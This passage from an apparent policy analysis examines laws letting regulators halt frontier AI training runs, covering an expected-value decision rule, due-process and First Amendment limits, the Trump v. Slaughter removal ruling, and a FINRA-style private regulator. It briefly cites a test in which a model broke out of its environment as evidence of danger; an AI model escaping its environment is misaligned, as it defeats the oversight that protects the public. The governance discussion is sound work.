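Delay usually lowers *e*, because some of the harm happens in the meantime or someone copies the weights. If the loss is $100 billion and the halt costs $2 billion, a lower *e* means the overseer needs to be more confident that the danger is real before ordering the halt.

| Share of the loss a halt would still avert | Chance of danger needed to justify it |
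|---|---|
| 80 per cent | Above 2.5 per cent |
| 40 per cent | Above 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Above 20 per cent |
| 2 per cent or less | No chance is high enough |

Waiting can still be sensible if it produces better evidence. Suppose evaluators estimate a 4 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and a two-week test would show whether it is. If it is dangerous, halting it now could avert 80 per cent of the harm, while halting it after the test could avert 40 per cent.

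| Choice | Calculation, in billions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halt fully now | 4% × $80 − $2 | $1.2 billion |
| Test first, then halt if the danger is real | 4% × ($40 − $2) | $1.52 billion |
| Halt for two weeks at a cost of $0.2 billion, test, then halt fully if the danger is real | 4% × ($80 − $2) − $0.2 | $2.92 billion |

The short halt does best because the overseer can still get the 80 per cent while it finds out whether it needs the expensive halt. The example assumes the test is always right, and a less reliable test would reduce the advantage.

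### Where the rule fails

Nobody can measure *p* for a kind of accident that has never happened. If experts' estimates run from 1 to 10 per cent and the threshold is 2.5 per cent, the formula does not settle whether to halt. It is also easy to manipulate. An official who claims that the loss could reach $10 trillion needs only a 0.025 per cent chance of it to justify a $2 billion halt, and hardly anyone could prove that the chance was smaller. A law should therefore require evidence of how the harm would come about, such as a test in which the model broke out of its environment, as well as an estimate of the harm's size.

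Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible losses. An overseer that makes hundreds of decisions can expect the good ones to make up for the bad ones, but not if one mistake kills millions of people. This is a reason to halt below the threshold when the harm would be permanent and the developer could resume later. But a halt can also be permanent if a small developer runs out of cash while its machines are idle.

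The formula counts everyone's losses equally, but the people deciding bear very few of them. A developer bears much of the loss from halting and would suffer only a small part of a catastrophe, so it will tend to halt too seldom. An official bears neither loss, but she may halt too often if the public would blame her for a disaster and not for lost sales, or too seldom if her minister mainly wants economic growth. Halting one developer may also avert very little harm if a rival is three weeks from finishing an equally dangerous model.

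### Writing the rule into a halt law

If the law requires less evidence for a short halt than for an extension, one credible test result might justify the first few days. The halt should lapse unless the overseer renews it, because otherwise a cautious official can leave it in place by doing nothing. Renewal should require the overseer to report what it has learned since the last order. Without that requirement, repeated renewals could extend a 72-hour halt for months on the same facts.

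Whether a court should review the halt before or after it starts depends on how fast *e* is falling. In the example above, a delay that halves the avertable share costs $1.6 billion on average, whereas ten idle days would cost the 90-day developer $20 million in rent, so review should come after the halt starts. When *e* is barely falling, a hearing before the halt costs little. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for review, send appeals to a designated federal court, and decide in advance whether a model may stay in use under interim safeguards while an appeal is pending.

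Whoever reviews the halt should ask, as with a mine inspector's order, whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. At a threshold of 2.5 per cent, 39 out of 40 halts would be false alarms, and every one could still have been the right decision. Dismissing an overseer after a few false alarms would prevent it from ordering a halt when the danger is real.

Restart conditions can follow from the same formula. A developer can show that the danger is less likely than it seemed, for example by passing a new test, or reduce the possible loss by limiting who can use the model. It can also improve its monitoring and shutdown procedures. The overseer can then let the work resume and watch it, because a later halt would still avert most of the harm.

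Decisions not to halt need written reasons too. An order to stop leaves a document that the developer can challenge, but an official who reads a warning and does nothing may leave no record of why. The overseer should write down its estimate of the chance that each warning is real, and publish these estimates once secrecy no longer matters. Outsiders could then check how accurate the estimates were, although this would take a long time. If the overseer correctly gave each of 40 warnings a 5 per cent chance of being real, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that none were.

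### Must the developer get a hearing first?

The US Constitution bars the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that courts weigh the private interest at stake, the government's interest and burdens, and the risk of a mistake together with the value of extra safeguards. These are much the same factors as those in the decision rule.

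A halted developer would probably cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they put up money to cover possible damages, without asking whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before suspension. But the Court has let officials act before any hearing in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food. Mark and Scher think a court would probably let the government withdraw a model's licence before a hearing if the danger was imminent. The emergency argument is harder to make about a training run whose dangers are months away, which strengthens the case for a hearing within days.

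Mark and Scher also suggest licences that lapse unless the developer renews them, since a developer has a weaker legal claim to a licence that has expired. They rely on a case in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it. Such licences would make it easier for the government to halt a developer, perhaps too easy, because an official could let a licence run out without giving reasons that anyone could test.

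### Is a halt a restraint on speech?

A developer might also argue that the First Amendment protects its model. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model and training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They think weights are probably unprotected, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to other people. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or model outputs are speech.

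On this view, the speech claim is weak against an order to stop a training run and stronger against an order to withdraw a tool that millions of people use to write. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a government off switch for any communications technology would be extremely dangerous if someone abused it. In 2010, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for emergencies, and the proposal failed partly because of similar fears.

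If a court treated a halt as a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before anyone speaks), it would probably look for clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify the restriction. The June 2026 directive set no security standard, so it would have been hard to defend under this test. The FRONTIER Act has clearer standards, but its long wait for court review could be a problem.

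An order forbidding researchers to publish a training method would face a much stricter test. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published material on the subject.

### The Slaughter decision

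The Constitution also limits who can hold a halt power. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional.

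The Supreme Court majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners. The Court said an agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, citing the FTC's power to issue binding orders backed by penalties as one example.

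An order to halt a training run closely fits that description. Congress can still create a federal board with the power to order halts, but it probably can't stop a president from dismissing the members for using that power or refusing to use it.

The Court left some exceptions open, including the Federal Reserve, specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and bodies that only investigate and inform. A Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss won her case the same day. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads the ruling more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI overseer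 has no comparable history to rely on.

Congress could instead make the board's decisions harder to control by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, both of which the Congressional Research Service mentions. On a board with members from both parties, these rules could require some support from the minority. They would make a partisan halt harder, but a president who wanted a training run to finish could prevent any halt by dismissing enough members to deny the board a quorum. Levin (2026), in *The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC*, recalls that the federal labour board lost its quorum when Trump dismissed a member in early 2025, and could not decide cases for nearly a year.

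One answer is to let any single member order a 72-hour halt and require a supermajority only to extend it. This would bring back some of the danger of the *liberum veto*, but would limit it to three days if no other member could repeat the order on the same facts. Congress could also separate the finding about a model from the order to halt it. An investigative body answerable to Congress could publish its conclusion, and an official whom the president can dismiss would then have 48 hours to halt the model or publish reasons for refusing. The president would still control the decision, but any refusal would be public.

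Federal judges hold office for life, so the president cannot dismiss them for granting a halt. But under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could grant one only if the Commerce Department asked, and the president controls the department. *Slaughter* does not apply to state officials, so California could protect the members of its own halt board from dismissal if its constitution allows it.

### A private regulator on the FINRA model

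Another way to keep an overseer independent of the president is to put it outside the government. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan.

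*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues against such a regulator. Morgan wrote it for the Washington Legal Foundation, where he is a lawyer. He argues that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who wield real executive authority to get their posts through a process that involves Congress. The Senate confirms the most senior officers, and the president can appoint junior ones alone only if Congress has allowed it. FINRA examines brokers, writes rules and enforces federal law, but its officials were not appointed this way. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too, because "the presidency can't be privatized".

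*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) offers the best reply. Under its design, a government supervisor would approve every rule the private body proposed, could write its own if those were inadequate, and would hear appeals, and a federal court could review its decisions. The private body would then be helping public officials who keep the final say, which courts have allowed. Thomas adds that, since *Slaughter*, independence has to come from the private board, whose members the president cannot remove.

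The two halves of this reply conflict, because every power that gives the supervisor more real control also gives the president more influence over the board's work. FINRA's history suggests that the balance tends to shift toward government control. In the system's early years, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. According to the Cato Institute, Congress expanded the SEC's control in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps.

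The courts have not settled Morgan's argument. In 2022 FINRA fined the brokerage Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging unreasonable fees, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. In 2024 an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed Alpine's wider challenge, ruling for FINRA on seven of eight counts and that she lacked jurisdiction over the eighth, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine plans to appeal. In March 2026 a court in North Carolina dismissed a broker's case on timing grounds. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026) claims that the judge nevertheless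 accepted the broker's constitutional argument, but the foundation represented the broker.

The 2024 ruling matters most for a halt power. If FINRA cannot expel a broker before the government has reviewed the decision, a private AI regulator probably cannot halt a developer without the same review. The Cato Institute would leave suspensions to a federal agency, or let them take effect only after a prompt agency review. Thomas also expects the supervisor to handle suspensions of released models, and would place that supervisor in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. The private board would matter more before release, because no model could be used, even inside the company, until it had passed the board's safety tests. This requirement works as a standstill rule for deployment, but the developer could still finish the training run.

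### Favouritism, capture and minimum compliance

A president who can dismiss the overseer can also press it to halt a company that has offended him. Levin describes a petition asking the Federal Communications Commission not to renew the licences of Disney's television stations, partly over alleged political bias in programmes on its ABC network. He expects the courts to protect Disney if the commission ever revokes the licences. But he also says many businesses stay silent for fear of retribution, so the threat can work even if nobody carries it out.

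A halt on an AI model could harm its developer before a court ruled on it. If two developers were about to release competing models, a three-week halt on one would give the other three weeks to sign up customers, and a judgment against the halt in the fourth week would not reverse those sign-ups.

The best protection against singling out one company is probably to publish the test for a halt in advance and run it on competitors' models too. If those models also fail, the overseer has to halt them or explain why it treated one company differently. Courts offer some help, because the Constitution forbids the government to treat one party differently from others in the same position without a rational basis. In the leading case, a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner named Olech before it would connect her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet.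 However, a rational basis is easy to find, so a disfavoured developer with one documented safety failure would probably lose.

The opposite danger is capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery because the developer supplies many of the figures in the decision rule. If the developer persuades the overseer that a halt would cost $8 billion instead of $2 billion, the chance of danger needed to justify the halt rises from 2.5 to 10 per cent. An overseer needs its own experts to challenge such claims. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn, and would fund these salaries through a levy on computing providers. He also wants independent board members to outnumber the industry's by two or three.

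A private body run partly by competitors could also become a cartel. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit on self-regulation, and Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from it. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, proposes that any mandatory scheme expire after five years unless it proves its worth. That might deter a cartel, but developers that found the scheme too strict could lobby against renewing it.

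Thierer's warning about companies doing only the legal minimum, "a sort of false baseline of safety", applies to a private regulator too. Thomas expects its members would have little reason to write more rules than the statute required. He would therefore let the supervisor demand a new rule by a deadline.

The objection is strongest against a checklist, because a developer that has ticked every box is safe from punishment. It is weaker against a halt power that depends on how a model behaves, because a developer can meet every written rule and still lose weeks of training if its model turns out to be dangerous. That gives the developer a reason to do more than the minimum. Restart conditions need the same care, since a company told only to install a filter may do nothing more. Leaving safety to competition doesn't guarantee care either. In June 2026, when no federal halt law existed, OpenAI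 let its evaluation continue after a security alert.
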